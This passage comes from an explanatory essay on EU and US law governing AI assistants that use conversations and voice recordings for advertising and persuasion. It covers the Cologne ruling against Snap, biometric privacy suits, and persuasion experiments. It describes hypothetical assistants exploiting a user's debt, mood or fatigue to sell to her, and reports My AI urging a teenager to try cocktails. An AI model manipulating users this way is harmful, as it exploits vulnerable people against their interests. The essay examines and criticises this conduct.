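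The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) sued Snap Group Limited, the London company that contracts with Snapchat's German users. The federation argued that Article 9 of the GDPR requires explicit consent because users tell the chatbot sensitive things, and that Snap had not obtained it. It also argued that none of the ordinary grounds in Article 6 applied. The federation also believes that the chatbot deliberately encourages people to share personal data, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026).

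The lawyer Pfitzer (2026) sets out Snap's answers in *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*. Snap argued that its American parent, not the London company, collected the data. It also said that it processed only data that wasn't sensitive, and that the ads depended on the context of the chat, not on a profile of the user. If users told the chatbot sensitive things against Snap's advice, Snap argued, they had forced that data on the company, and Article 9 should not apply. Otherwise, Snap relied on legitimate interests.

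#### The order

Landgericht Köln upheld the claim in full on 17 September 2026 in *33 O 120/24* (2026). The order forbids Snap from processing personal data collected through My AI for advertising without a legal ground, in the way the notice described. It also forbids Snap from obtaining consent to advertising through pre-ticked boxes and from preselecting alcohol and gambling as advertising topics in minors' accounts. Each breach can cost Snap up to €250,000 or lead to up to six months' detention for members of its board.

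The judgment wasn't final as of 16 October (Hesse, 2026, *Landgericht Köln*), so a higher court may still change it. But the federation can enforce the three bans provisionally if it puts up €20,000 as security (Rijo, 2026, *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*).

#### The reasoning under Article 9

The judges found that My AI invites sensitive disclosures. It greeted new users by saying they could ask it all kinds of questions. Snap advised people elsewhere not to share sensitive information, but the court called this a non-binding suggestion on a subpage that most users would never see. Teenagers were even more likely to confide in the chatbot because they are less aware of the risks than adults. The German blog de lege data's *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026) adds that Snap's own pleadings helped show that it processed what people wrote, since the company had told the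 court that it used their text queries to decide whether to show an ad in My AI and which one.

The argument about data that users force on a company failed because of Meta v Bundeskartellamt, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union had held that Article 9 applies whether or not a company is trying to obtain sensitive information. The Court had also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when collecting them, the Article 9 prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. The Cologne judges concluded that Article 9 takes precedence over Article 6. Föhlisch's *LG Köln* reproduces passages in which they state that a company can't rely on an Article 6 ground when no exception in Article 9 applies.

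The judges also found that Snap would have lost even if Article 9 had not applied. Pressing "Okay" on the notice was not consent. Snap could not rely on legitimate interests because it had not told users about those interests when it collected their data, a point the judges took from the SNCF case. They did not decide whether Snap's interests would have outweighed those of its users, but doubted that the balance would favour a service aimed partly at minors.

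#### What the ruling means for other assistants

Snap's defence that its ads were merely contextual resembles OpenAI's description of generic ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI is in a better position because it names its legal ground and tries to keep ads away from minors and sensitive topics. But software has to examine a conversation to recognise that it concerns health and keep ads away from it. A court might see this examination as a safeguard, or as the processing that Article 9 prohibits without explicit consent.

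The ruling could also protect Marta's remark about her debt, even though debt isn't special category data. The company received it together with her remark about sleeping badly, which may count as health data. If it does, then on the Cologne court's reading the whole conversation falls under Article 9, and the company could not rely on legitimate interests to use the part about money for advertising. The company might try to avoid this by extracting the debt as a separate memory, but that would not help if the test applies at the moment of collection.

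The difficulty with this reasoning is its breadth. An assistant that answers a question about insomnia also processes health data, so by the same logic it seems to need explicit consent to give ordinary answers. De lege data points out that job applicants volunteer disabilities in cover letters and customers describe illnesses in contact forms, and that no organisation can prevent this entirely. Pfitzer expects the reasoning to extend to customer service bots and shop assistants. An appeal court that found this result unworkable might narrow the rule, perhaps by looking more closely at what a company does with a disclosure. It would find it easiest to keep the prohibition on using a disclosure to sell something.

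The case was about advertising and did not cover the chatbot's own recommendations. In a test that Hesse describes, My AI suggested alcoholic cocktails to a user posing as a 14-year-old girl and urged her to try them. The order stops Snap from preselecting alcohol as an advertising topic for her but doesn't address the chatbot's reply.

### Training a model and persuading a user

Much of the current debate among regulators and legislators is about using people's conversations with AI assistants to train models. Permission for training doesn't extend to using Marta's conversations to persuade her, because the purposes and the risks differ. Training uses many people's data to change how the model behaves toward everyone, while persuasion uses Marta's data to change what she does.

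Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies on behalf of the whole EU. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026), it reported that several of them had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents or other personalized tools could reach. After talks with the DPC, they committed not to. The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion on people's private space and says it doesn't comply with the GDPR. It was also concerned that when people write to someone who uses an agent, the agent may read their messages even though they have probably never heard of it.

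The Commission was less absolute about special category data. It told the companies that they may not train on such data unless they comply fully with the GDPR, and it obtained commitments from several of them. The statement covers only training, not persuasion, though the Commission plans to keep examining other data protection issues that agents raise. If a regulator considers training on someone's private messages a serious intrusion, it may well object to an agent that searches them for ways to sell her something, but the Commission has not yet addressed that.

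On 1 October 2026, the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony warned of the privacy risks of personalized advertising in AI chatbots, the use closest to the loan offer (LfD Niedersachsen, 2026). The warning doesn't bind companies. It came two weeks after the Cologne judgment and about five weeks after ads reached ChatGPT in Germany.

#### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is considering amendments that would make training easier. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package, and the member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents that position as a way to simplify the rules on data protection, privacy and cyber incident reporting.

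The journalist Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that, under that position, a company could train AI on personal data without consent if this serves its legitimate interests. Article 6 would remain the legal ground, which Rudl considers rather shaky, and people would have a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides will then have to negotiate a common text. The GDPR therefore still applied unchanged in December 2026.

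None of this would by itself give a company a ground for persuading Marta. But the Commission's original proposal covered operating an AI system as well as developing one, and generating a reply to Marta is part of operating an assistant. If that wording survived, a company could claim that choosing a persuasive tone serves its legitimate interest in running its product. This would make it easier to show a legitimate interest, which was never the difficult step, but the company would still face the questions about need and balance.

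Training and persuading are hardest to tell apart when a reward model is trained to predict which replies lead to renewals. The company would use Marta's past conversations to make the assistant better at persuading other people, and their conversations to persuade her. A broad permission to train could cover that use of Marta's conversations. The company needs a separate legal ground when the finished system uses information about her debt to choose a reply.

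### What the AI Act forbids

Some persuasion is illegal in the EU whatever legal ground a company has, even if the user consents. Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation. All of the following must be true of the AI system:

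- It uses techniques that work below a person's awareness, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

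Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability arising from a person's age, disability, or particular social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of materially distorting that person's behaviour. Significant harm to someone must again result or be reasonably likely. The system need not use a hidden or deceptive technique.

The reassuring reply would probably fall outside both. Every sentence in it may be true, and a court might doubt that a soothing tone appreciably impairs Marta's ability to decide. Even if it does, the harm is a monthly subscription fee, which would rarely be significant. The act's preamble describes significant harm as a sufficiently important effect on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. It also allows for harm that builds up over time, which might help someone who had paid for years for something she could not afford.

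The loan offer comes closer to being forbidden. An expensive loan can do serious financial damage to someone who is already in debt, so the offer could meet the harm requirement. The system might also exploit Marta's economic situation, but the preamble's example is people living in extreme poverty, and a person with ordinary debts and a steady income may not qualify. The company could argue that it showed a labelled advertisement with honest terms, since the preamble allows common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising, if they comply with the law. Holding the ad back until Marta sounded exhausted would weaken that defence considerably.

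The company need not have intended harm, because the effect is enough, but an investigator would have to show that this system changed this person's decision.

### What the Digital Services Act forbids

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, bans ads based on profiling that uses special category data. The ban applies even if the profiling doesn't harm or manipulate anyone, and it has no exception for consent. So even if Marta explicitly agreed to see ads based on her health information, a service covered by the rule could not show them to her.

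The rule may not cover ChatGPT. It applies to online platforms, which the act defines as services that store information and make it available to the public at a user's request, and a private conversation with an assistant isn't available to the public. Facebook and Instagram clearly qualify, so if Meta brought its use of AI conversations for ads to the EU, it could not choose an ad for someone's feed by profiling what they had told Meta AI about their religion.

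MLex's *OpenAI ads' use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026) reports that by 1 September 2026 the European Commission had designated ChatGPT under the act as a very large online search engine. The act defines search engines separately from platforms, and designation doesn't turn a search engine into a platform. The wording of Article 26(3) therefore doesn't obviously cover an ad beneath a private ChatGPT conversation. It could cover ads around any part of the service where users publish material for everyone.

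Designation does bring other duties, which begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. OpenAI will have to assess the systemic risks that ChatGPT poses, including risks to data protection and consumer protection, and take steps to reduce them. It will also have to keep a public archive of the ads it shows. The Commission could treat advertising based on sensitive conversations as a systemic risk, but without a ban to rely on, it would have to show this case by case.

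Sandro Gozi, a liberal member of the European Parliament who led its work on transparency rules for online political ads, asked just before the designation whether existing EU rules can prevent ads that use sensitive information people shared with an AI to target them.

### Persuasion outside both bans

A company promoting its own product is largely outside the Digital Services Act's ban, even on a platform. The act defines an advertisement as something a service shows in return for payment, and nobody pays the company to recommend its own plan. The reassuring reply would therefore fall outside the ban even if Marta's health information had shaped it. An ad based only on her debt would also fall outside the ban. A company could also argue that choosing an ad from one message isn't profiling, though a single message can be enough to evaluate someone.

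The AI Act's bans do not cover most persuasion that causes only modest harm. An assistant could learn which worries make a user agree to things and use them to sell her slightly more than she wanted every month, without any single sale crossing the harm threshold. It could also change her opinion of a product or a politician without causing harm that a court could identify. The bans also do not cover honest argument that serves her own goals, such as the strict reminders about smoking.

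Older consumer law covers some of these cases. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits traders from misleading consumers or putting undue pressure on them. When authorities judge whether a practice is aggressive, they must consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. An assistant that knows Marta is in debt and sleeping badly, and uses this to stop her from cancelling, might fit that description even if it causes no significant harm. The directive covers only commercial dealings with consumers, so it would not apply to an assistant that used the same knowledge to change her vote.

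## When a voice sample is protected as biometric data

Marta recorded a sample of her voice so the assistant could tell her apart from her family. Several laws protect a voice more strictly than a remark about debt, but mostly when software uses it, or could use it, to identify the speaker. The recording also contains signs of her mood, which are more useful than her identity to a company that wants to persuade her.

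### From a recording to a voiceprint or a mood

A digital recording stores thousands of air pressure measurements per second. To turn it into a voiceprint, software typically cuts it into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures the energy at each frequency in each slice. These measurements depend on the words and on the speaker's throat, mouth and habits of speech. A neural network then condenses them into a list of numbers called an embedding, the same kind of list that memory systems use to compare facts. Engineers train the network on many speakers until two recordings of one person produce similar lists even when the words differ.

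When Marta sets up the feature, the software stores the list from her sample, a. When somebody speaks later, it computes a new list, b, and scores how alike the two are:

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the lists' overall size. The closer s is to 1, the more alike the voices are. If s exceeds a threshold the company has chosen, the software treats the speaker as Marta. It might mistake her sister for her if the threshold is low, or reject Marta when she has a cold if it is high.

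Software can also estimate mood from the same slices. Engineers train a network on recordings that listeners have labelled angry, sad or calm, and it learns what angry voices have in common, whoever is speaking. They can do the same for age or accent. The result for Marta might be "sad, 80% likely", which doesn't identify her because it fits millions of people. But the embedding used to produce that label may keep enough of her individual sound to identify her, even if the company never tries to.

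McDonald's relied on this difference when a customer sued over software that took drive-through orders in Illinois. According to *Class Action Claims McDonald's Collected Ill. Drive-Through Customers' Voiceprints Without Consent*, he alleged that the software measured pitch and volume, worked out customers' age, gender, accent and national origin, and recognised returning customers by voice and number plate to show them menu items based on past visits. Privacy World's *Nothing to Supersize Here* (2021) recounts McDonald's reply that the patent he cited described software that could identify accents, gender and age but did not describe extracting a voiceprint. McDonald's later asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that its system recognised speech and could not recognise speakers. The parties agreed to drop the suit shortly afterwards, according to Jones Day's *McDonald's obtains dismissal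 after moving for summary judgment on BIPA claims* (2023), an account by the company's own lawyers, so the court did not rule on the argument at that stage.

### The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act

The main American lawsuits over voiceprints rely on the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008). The act protects "biometric identifiers", which are retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It also protects "biometric information", meaning information based on one of these identifiers and used to identify someone. The act doesn't define "voiceprint". It excludes photographs from the identifiers but doesn't mention sound recordings, and it has no rule about emotion.

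Under BIPA, before a company collects a person's voiceprint, it must tell them in writing that it is collecting it, for what specific purpose, and how long it will store and use it. It must also obtain a written release, which since August 2024 can be an electronic signature. "To tell members of your household apart" would be a specific purpose for Marta's sample. BIPA has no compatibility test for later uses. But if the company later used her voiceprint to choose offers for her, she could argue that it had never told her about that purpose and that her release did not cover it.

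The act also forbids a company to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" a voiceprint. Unlike the rule on disclosure, this one makes no exception for consent, so the company could not sell Marta's voiceprint to an advertiser even if she agreed. It is less clear whether a company "profits" from a voiceprint by using it to win a renewal. The phrase "otherwise profit from" comes at the end of a list of transactions, and the company would argue that it covers only similar ones.

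Companies must publish a schedule for destroying voiceprints. They must delete each voiceprint when they have satisfied the initial purpose for collecting it or within three years of the person's last contact with them, whichever comes first. If Marta switched off speaker recognition for good, the company could not keep her voiceprint in case the sales team found a use for it.

Anyone whose rights a company has violated can sue. A court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual damages if they are higher, plus legal fees. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company could violate the act anew with every scan of the same employee's fingerprint. The legislature responded in August 2024 by limiting a person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from them by the same method, with a similar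 limit for repeated disclosures to the same recipient. If an assistant had unlawfully computed Marta's voiceprint for each of 10,000 commands, she could have asked for $10 million under the court's reading, at $1,000 per violation. The amended act would allow her $1,000.

The act doesn't apply to financial institutions covered by the main federal law on financial privacy, so it may not cover a bank's own voice assistant. Yet a bank has an interest in knowing when a customer sounds worried about money.

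### What courts have decided about voices

#### Alexa and Siri

Alexa's Voice ID recognises who in the household is speaking, as Marta wanted her assistant to do. In Wilcosky v. Amazon, users allege that Amazon made voiceprints for this feature without the notice and release that BIPA requires. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes how people enrolled. A screen explained that Voice ID would let Alexa learn their voice, recognise them and "provide enhanced personalization". Users agreed to the "creation, use, improvement, and storage" of their voice ID and then spoke several phrases. The plaintiffs say that no prompt explicitly told them Amazon was creating a voiceprint or a biometric identifier.

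Amazon denies that Voice ID creates voiceprints in the legal sense. It also argues that users gave informed consent, citing its expert's survey, in which about 87% of participants took the disclosures to mean that Amazon collected a biometric voiceprint. The two arguments are in tension, although a defendant may make both.

On 6 November 2025, Judge Franklin Valderrama certified a class action, allowing the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 2014. He left both of Amazon's arguments for a later stage, because the court could answer them for the whole class at once. About 1.18 million users with Illinois billing addresses had enrolled by June 2023. If each recovered $1,000 once, Amazon would owe about $1.18 billion, but the judge noted that damages under BIPA are discretionary.

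A federal appeals court refused on 13 March 2026 to hear Amazon's appeal against certification, according to *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025, updated 7 October 2026). Mediation in February had produced no settlement, and the parties had scheduled another session for 29 October.

The case against Apple doesn't depend on enrolment. On 29 January 2026, in Zaluda v. Apple, a state court in Chicago certified a class of Illinois residents who had used Siri since September 2014. Apple estimated that it had between 2.6 and 3.9 million Siri users in Illinois during that period. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick (2026) explain in *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* that Siri computes lists of numbers, called feature vectors, from every utterance to recognise the words. The plaintiffs argue that these vectors could also identify the speaker. The judge found the claim plausible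 enough to proceed as a class action but did not decide whether the vectors are voiceprints.

That theory could also apply to mood detection. A model that detects sadness computes numbers from each utterance too, and if those numbers could identify Marta, her lawyers could argue that they are a voiceprint, even though the company only wanted to know how she felt.

#### Meta and the question of capability

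Natalie Delgado, who lives in Illinois, used Facebook Messenger to dictate messages, send recordings and make calls. According to Courthouse News, her complaint alleges that Meta encoded her voice and used it to refine an acoustic model that could then recognise her. Meta replied that BIPA doesn't cover mere recordings and that the company never used her recordings to identify her.

In May 2026, Judge Susan Illston refused to decide the case in Meta's favour without a trial. She unsealed her decision in June. She found a factual dispute over whether Meta can identify Delgado from her recordings, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026). *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, quotes the judge's test as "BIPA applies if it could." Delgado had offered evidence that Meta could link voices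 to users through their accounts and through systems that estimate likely matches. The judge did not find that Meta had broken the law. She rejected the argument that a voiceprint requires formal enrolment, but declined to define when a recording becomes one.

Her test comes from earlier cases about faces. She discussed one of them, Zellmer v. Meta, in *Order Re*, a January 2025 ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California on what evidence Meta had to hand over. In Zellmer, Facebook users had uploaded photos of a friend who had no account, and Meta's software had computed a "face signature" from them. Meta won that appeal in 2024 because the signatures could not identify anyone. The appeal judges also approved the rule that the act applies if a company could identify someone from the data, whether or not it does.

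MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) reports that Meta asked in June for permission to appeal immediately. Meta argues that a recording doesn't become a voiceprint just because a company has the technology to convert it into data that, combined with other data, could identify the speaker. The objection is reasonable, since on the broadest reading of the term, a large technology company would hold a voiceprint whenever it stored a voicemail. But if only actual use counted, a company could collect voices for years without notice and later decide to identify people from them.

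#### Training data, Walmart and Zoom

In May 2026 Illinois journalists, podcasters, audiobook narrators and other voice professionals filed nine related suits in Chicago. The defendants are Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. Yelovets's *When a voice becomes data* summarises the plaintiffs' central claim that the companies derived voiceprints from publicly available recordings to build voice software without the notice and releases that BIPA requires. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026) quotes Apple's lawyers as replying that the plaintiffs show only that their recordings are on the internet, not that Apple used them. Meta called the claims incorrect. In August the nine cases were before seven judges, and Apple had asked for one judge to hear them all.

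The complaint in one of these cases, Loevy's *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026), points out that Amazon's documentation for its business voice products uses the word "voiceprint", and that its terms require customers of some of those products to comply with BIPA. This is evidence that Amazon knew about BIPA, but not that it trained on these plaintiffs' voices.

The complaint customers filed against Walmart in August 2026 is closer to Marta's problem because it challenges a vague statement of purpose. They allege that Walmart uses AI to create voiceprints from calls to its customer service line. As Robert (2026) reports in *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers' voice prints*, callers hear only that Walmart may record the call and their voice "for business purposes, including fraud prevention". The plaintiffs object that the notice doesn't reveal the other purposes or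 who receives the voiceprints. If a court agreed, a company that collected Marta's voiceprint "to personalize your experience" would struggle to defend its notice too.

Two people sued Zoom the following month over AI Companion, which transcribes and summarises meetings. Richards (2026), in *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*, describes a test that the plaintiffs say their side carried out. They recorded a meeting and gave Scribe, a Zoom developer tool that reportedly uses the same technology, the audio and short unlabelled samples of the participants' voices. Scribe allegedly matched each sample to the right person's speech by voice alone. According to the complaint, Zoom left meeting hosts to obtain consent, and guests without accounts saw only a pop-up notice that AI Companion was on. A home assistant could create the same problem, because even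 if Marta has agreed to a voiceprint, a system that tells her apart from her sister has to analyse her sister's voice too.

### Recordings as recordings

Regulators and courts can also deal with recordings that nobody has turned into voiceprints. In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice obtained $25 million from Amazon over Alexa, a case that the Loevy complaint cites. The government alleged that Amazon had kept children's recordings indefinitely by default, had not fully carried out parents' deletion requests, and had used the retained recordings to improve Alexa. The case relied on children's privacy law and on the Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices, so the government did not have to prove that Amazon could identify a child by voice. The government did not accuse Amazon of using the children's voices to persuade them.

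A private suit in Seattle makes related claims under consumer protection law. The plaintiffs say that Amazon failed to disclose that Alexa devices can wake by mistake, and that it kept and used the resulting recordings even after confirming the error. On 31 March, the court granted part of Amazon's motion for summary judgment (*Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

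If Marta's provider had broken a promise to use her sample only to recognise her, a deception claim would help her more than a BIPA claim, because she would not have to show that a mood score is a voiceprint.

### Texas and Washington

The Texas Legislature's *Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier* also lists voiceprints without defining them. A company must inform a person and get their consent before capturing their voiceprint for a commercial purpose. The consent need not be in writing, and the company need not state a specific purpose. But it must delete the voiceprint within a reasonable time, and no later than a year after the purpose expires. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

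That leaves Marta with no claim of her own in Texas, but the attorney general has used these powers. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) cites a $1.4 billion settlement with Meta in 2024. Texas also accused Google in 2022 of capturing voiceprints through Google Assistant, and Google settled that and other privacy claims for $1.375 billion in 2025.

Since 1 January 2026, the Texas law has exempted the use of biometric identifiers to develop, train or offer AI systems, unless somebody uses the system to identify a specific individual. Marta's speaker recognition is used to identify specific individuals, so the exemption would not cover it. But a company could use her voiceprint to train a mood detector without her consent. If it captured the voiceprint for training and then used it for another commercial purpose, the rules on disclosure, security and deletion would apply again, but the company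 would not have to ask her about the new purpose.

Washington's law looks more like purpose limitation. The Washington State Legislature's *Biometric Identifiers* (2017) (RCW 19.375) bars a company that has enrolled someone's identifier for a commercial purpose from using it in a way that is "materially inconsistent" with the original terms, unless the person consents to new ones. On its face, that would stop a company from reusing a voiceprint that Marta gave it only for recognition.

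Two definitions remove most of that protection. The law defines a commercial purpose as selling or disclosing the identifier to a third party so that it can market goods or services unrelated to the original transaction. If a company keeps Marta's voiceprint to itself and uses it to sell her its own plan, that use falls outside the definition. The loan offer would also fall outside it if the company matched the ad to her itself.

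The other problem is that the definition of a biometric identifier includes a voiceprint but excludes an "audio recording or data generated therefrom". Software normally makes a voiceprint from recorded sound, so the exclusion seems to cover voiceprints too. When the law was new, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington's New Biometric Privacy Law* (2017) warned that it might exempt speaker recognition, depending on how courts read it. A court could give the word "voiceprint" some effect by applying the law to measurements taken directly from a live voice. That would be odd, because a company could then avoid the law by saving the sound first. Counsel Stack's *Wash. Rev. Code § 19.375.010* (2026) reproduces the 2026 text, which still contains the exclusion. As in Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the law.

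Washington residents may be better protected by the My Health My Data Act of 2023. Eduverse's *Washington — RCW 19.375 (biometric identifiers)* calls it the broader of the two laws because it treats biometric data as health data, covers health information that a company infers from other data, and lets people sue. An assistant that inferred from Marta's voice that she was depressed might be covered even if it never identified her by voice. Passing irritation is less likely to count as health information.

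### European rules on voices and emotions

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. An ordinary recording of Marta is personal data, but it doesn't become biometric data until software turns it into a voiceprint.

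Article 9 covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely, and the exception that suits an assistant is explicit consent. The European Data Protection Board took the same view of voice recognition in its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants. The company therefore needs Marta's explicit consent to use her voice sample to tell her apart from her family. If it analyses the sample for sadness, it isn't trying to identify her, so the rule on biometric data doesn't apply. The analysis could still come under Article 9 as health data, for instance if the software inferred that she was depressed.

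The GDPR still covers the mood score as ordinary personal data. The company needs a legal ground for the score, and because Marta gave the sample for recognition, it must also follow the general rules on using data for a new purpose. She is much better protected under the GDPR than in Illinois, where the act usually doesn't apply at all to a use outside its definition of a voiceprint.

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Its definition of biometric data omits the GDPR's wording about unique identification. A company might still argue that a voice counts only if the software can identify the speaker, because the act's preamble calls for interpreting the term in light of the GDPR. Under that reading, the emotion rules would cover few systems, since software can usually infer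 an emotion without identifying the person.

The act bans inferring emotions in workplaces and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the act's prohibitions, the ban stops a call centre from tracking its employees' emotions through their voices, but not its customers'. Marta is a customer, so her main protection is a duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is being used on them, which the act scheduled to apply from August 2026. The act also classes such systems as high-risk, which brings requirements such as risk management and human oversight, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

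The preamble narrows the definition to emotions such as happiness, sadness, anger and shame, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A company that held back a loan ad until Marta sounded sad would be using emotion recognition. If it waited until she sounded exhausted, it could argue that it was not, even though tiredness may weaken her judgement just as much. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities would still apply, but both require significant harm.

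A company could also infer her worry from the words she types. Text isn't biometric data, so the emotion rules don't cover that inference.

### The two uses of Marta's sample

The table shows how these laws apply to the same recording, first when it is used to recognise Marta and then when it is used to find cues for choosing a persuasive reply. For the American laws, it assumes that she lives in the state concerned. No court has ruled on these exact facts, so the results are interpretations of the statutes and the cases.

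| Law | Used to recognise her | Used to judge her mood and persuade her |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois BIPA | Written notice of the specific purpose and a written release | Probably outside the act, unless the company could also identify her from the data |
| Texas | Notice and consent | Mood score probably outside the law |
| Washington RCW 19.375 | Probably outside the law if the company keeps the voiceprint to itself | Outside the law |
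| GDPR | Explicit consent | A legal ground and the rules on new purposes; Article 9 if it reveals her health |
| EU AI Act | No ban on recognising a user who has enrolled | A duty to inform her if the system infers emotion |

The exception in the first row could be large. Marta's provider already holds her voiceprint and can match any later recording to it. On Judge Illston's test, her later recordings might therefore count as voiceprints too, and the company would have to give written notice of the specific purpose of collecting them, including persuasion. But this protection depends on whether a company happens to have built speaker recognition. A rival that never had could analyse the same tired or anxious voice in Illinois without telling anyone.

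### Whether to close the gap

The strictest rules thus apply to a use that Marta requested and that does her little harm. She has less protection against the use that could cost her money, and in some American states she has almost none. A legislature could respond by extending biometric laws to any trait that software infers from a voice.

One reason to do so is that identification adds little to what the company knows. Marta is logged in, so it already has her name, her payment details and her old chats. Her mood is new information, and the company gets it while she is deciding. She also has less control over it, because she can choose not to mention her debt but can hardly ask a question aloud without revealing how she sounds.

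The Illinois legislature gave a different reason for protecting biometrics, explaining in its findings that a person can change a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint or a voice. This reasoning doesn't extend to moods, because they pass. Anyone who wants to protect information about moods has to argue from the risk of exploitation, as philosophers who write about manipulation do. That argument supports restricting how companies use the information more than restricting its collection.

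Some uses of tone are also worth protecting, such as taking more care with a child or choosing gentler words for someone in distress. If every inference from tone required a written release, many people would miss these benefits, and a child could not sign one. At $1,000 a person in damages, a company with a million users in Illinois would risk $1 billion if it failed to get releases, so it might choose to ignore signs of distress.

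Such a law would also be difficult to draft. In a model that takes in audio directly, Marta's tone may change which reply is most likely without a separate step that labels her as sad. Companies could easily avoid a law that covered only explicit labels, but a law that covered every effect of tone would apply to almost any assistant that accepts speech. The AI Act already has a version of this problem, because a company can argue that its assistant's purpose is conversation, not inferring emotions.

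A narrower rule would let assistants respond to a voice for safety, accessibility or comfort, but require companies to get separate permission before using the same cues to sell something or change the user's mind. It would apply whether or not the software could identify the speaker, and it could treat tiredness like sadness. The smoking coach could still sound sterner when Marta sounds tempted, if she had asked for that.

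Violations of this rule, like those of other rules about influence, are hard to prove. To tell whether a gentle reply was meant to be kind or to sell something, an investigator would need the company's instructions to the model, the model's training objective and a record of which signals the system used. A company whose system responds to a live voice has little reason to keep such a record unless the law requires it.

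## Whether a user's own data makes an assistant more persuasive

To measure what Marta's data adds, an experimenter would run the same assistant with the same instructions, once with the data and once without, and compare how much it persuaded people like her. Few experiments do exactly this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly personalized the AI's messages. Many others compare AI with human writers, which tests the quality of the writing but doesn't show how much the data adds.

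### The largest experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Most of them talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

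The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. In the first experiment, they put the participant's starting rating and reasons into the prompt. In the later experiments, they added nine details, such as age, ideology and trust in AI, and used all this information to train models on earlier conversations and to help a reward model choose replies.

Across all three methods, personalization added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The effect is probably real, but only about a twentieth the size of the average conversation's effect.

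Other changes raised persuasiveness more than personalization did. Telling the model to be persuasive produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling it to argue with facts and evidence produced 10.6, a gain of 27%. Post-training, which is the training done after the initial stage, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. On open models, using a reward model to choose replies added 2.3 points.

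The gap is narrower for commercial models, the kind Marta uses. For these, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average, not far from the estimate for personalization. A company that had already trained its model well might therefore find both methods about equally worth trying.

The 0.43 points also reflect only what the extra data added. Even without that data, the model could read and respond to what participants wrote during the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average. If Marta explains her debt while asking about her plan, the assistant can use the debt in its argument without drawing on its memory.

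### GPT-4 in debates

A smaller experiment is often cited as evidence that personal data makes AI much more persuasive. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked Americans for their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They then paired each participant with another person or GPT-4 for a debate of about ten minutes, on a question such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. In some debates, the opponent could see the participant's personal details. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

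The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900 people. It reports that when GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% more people. If r is the ratio between the odds, the share of unequal contests that the more persuasive side wins is

r / (1 + r) = 1.812 / 2.812 = 64.4%.

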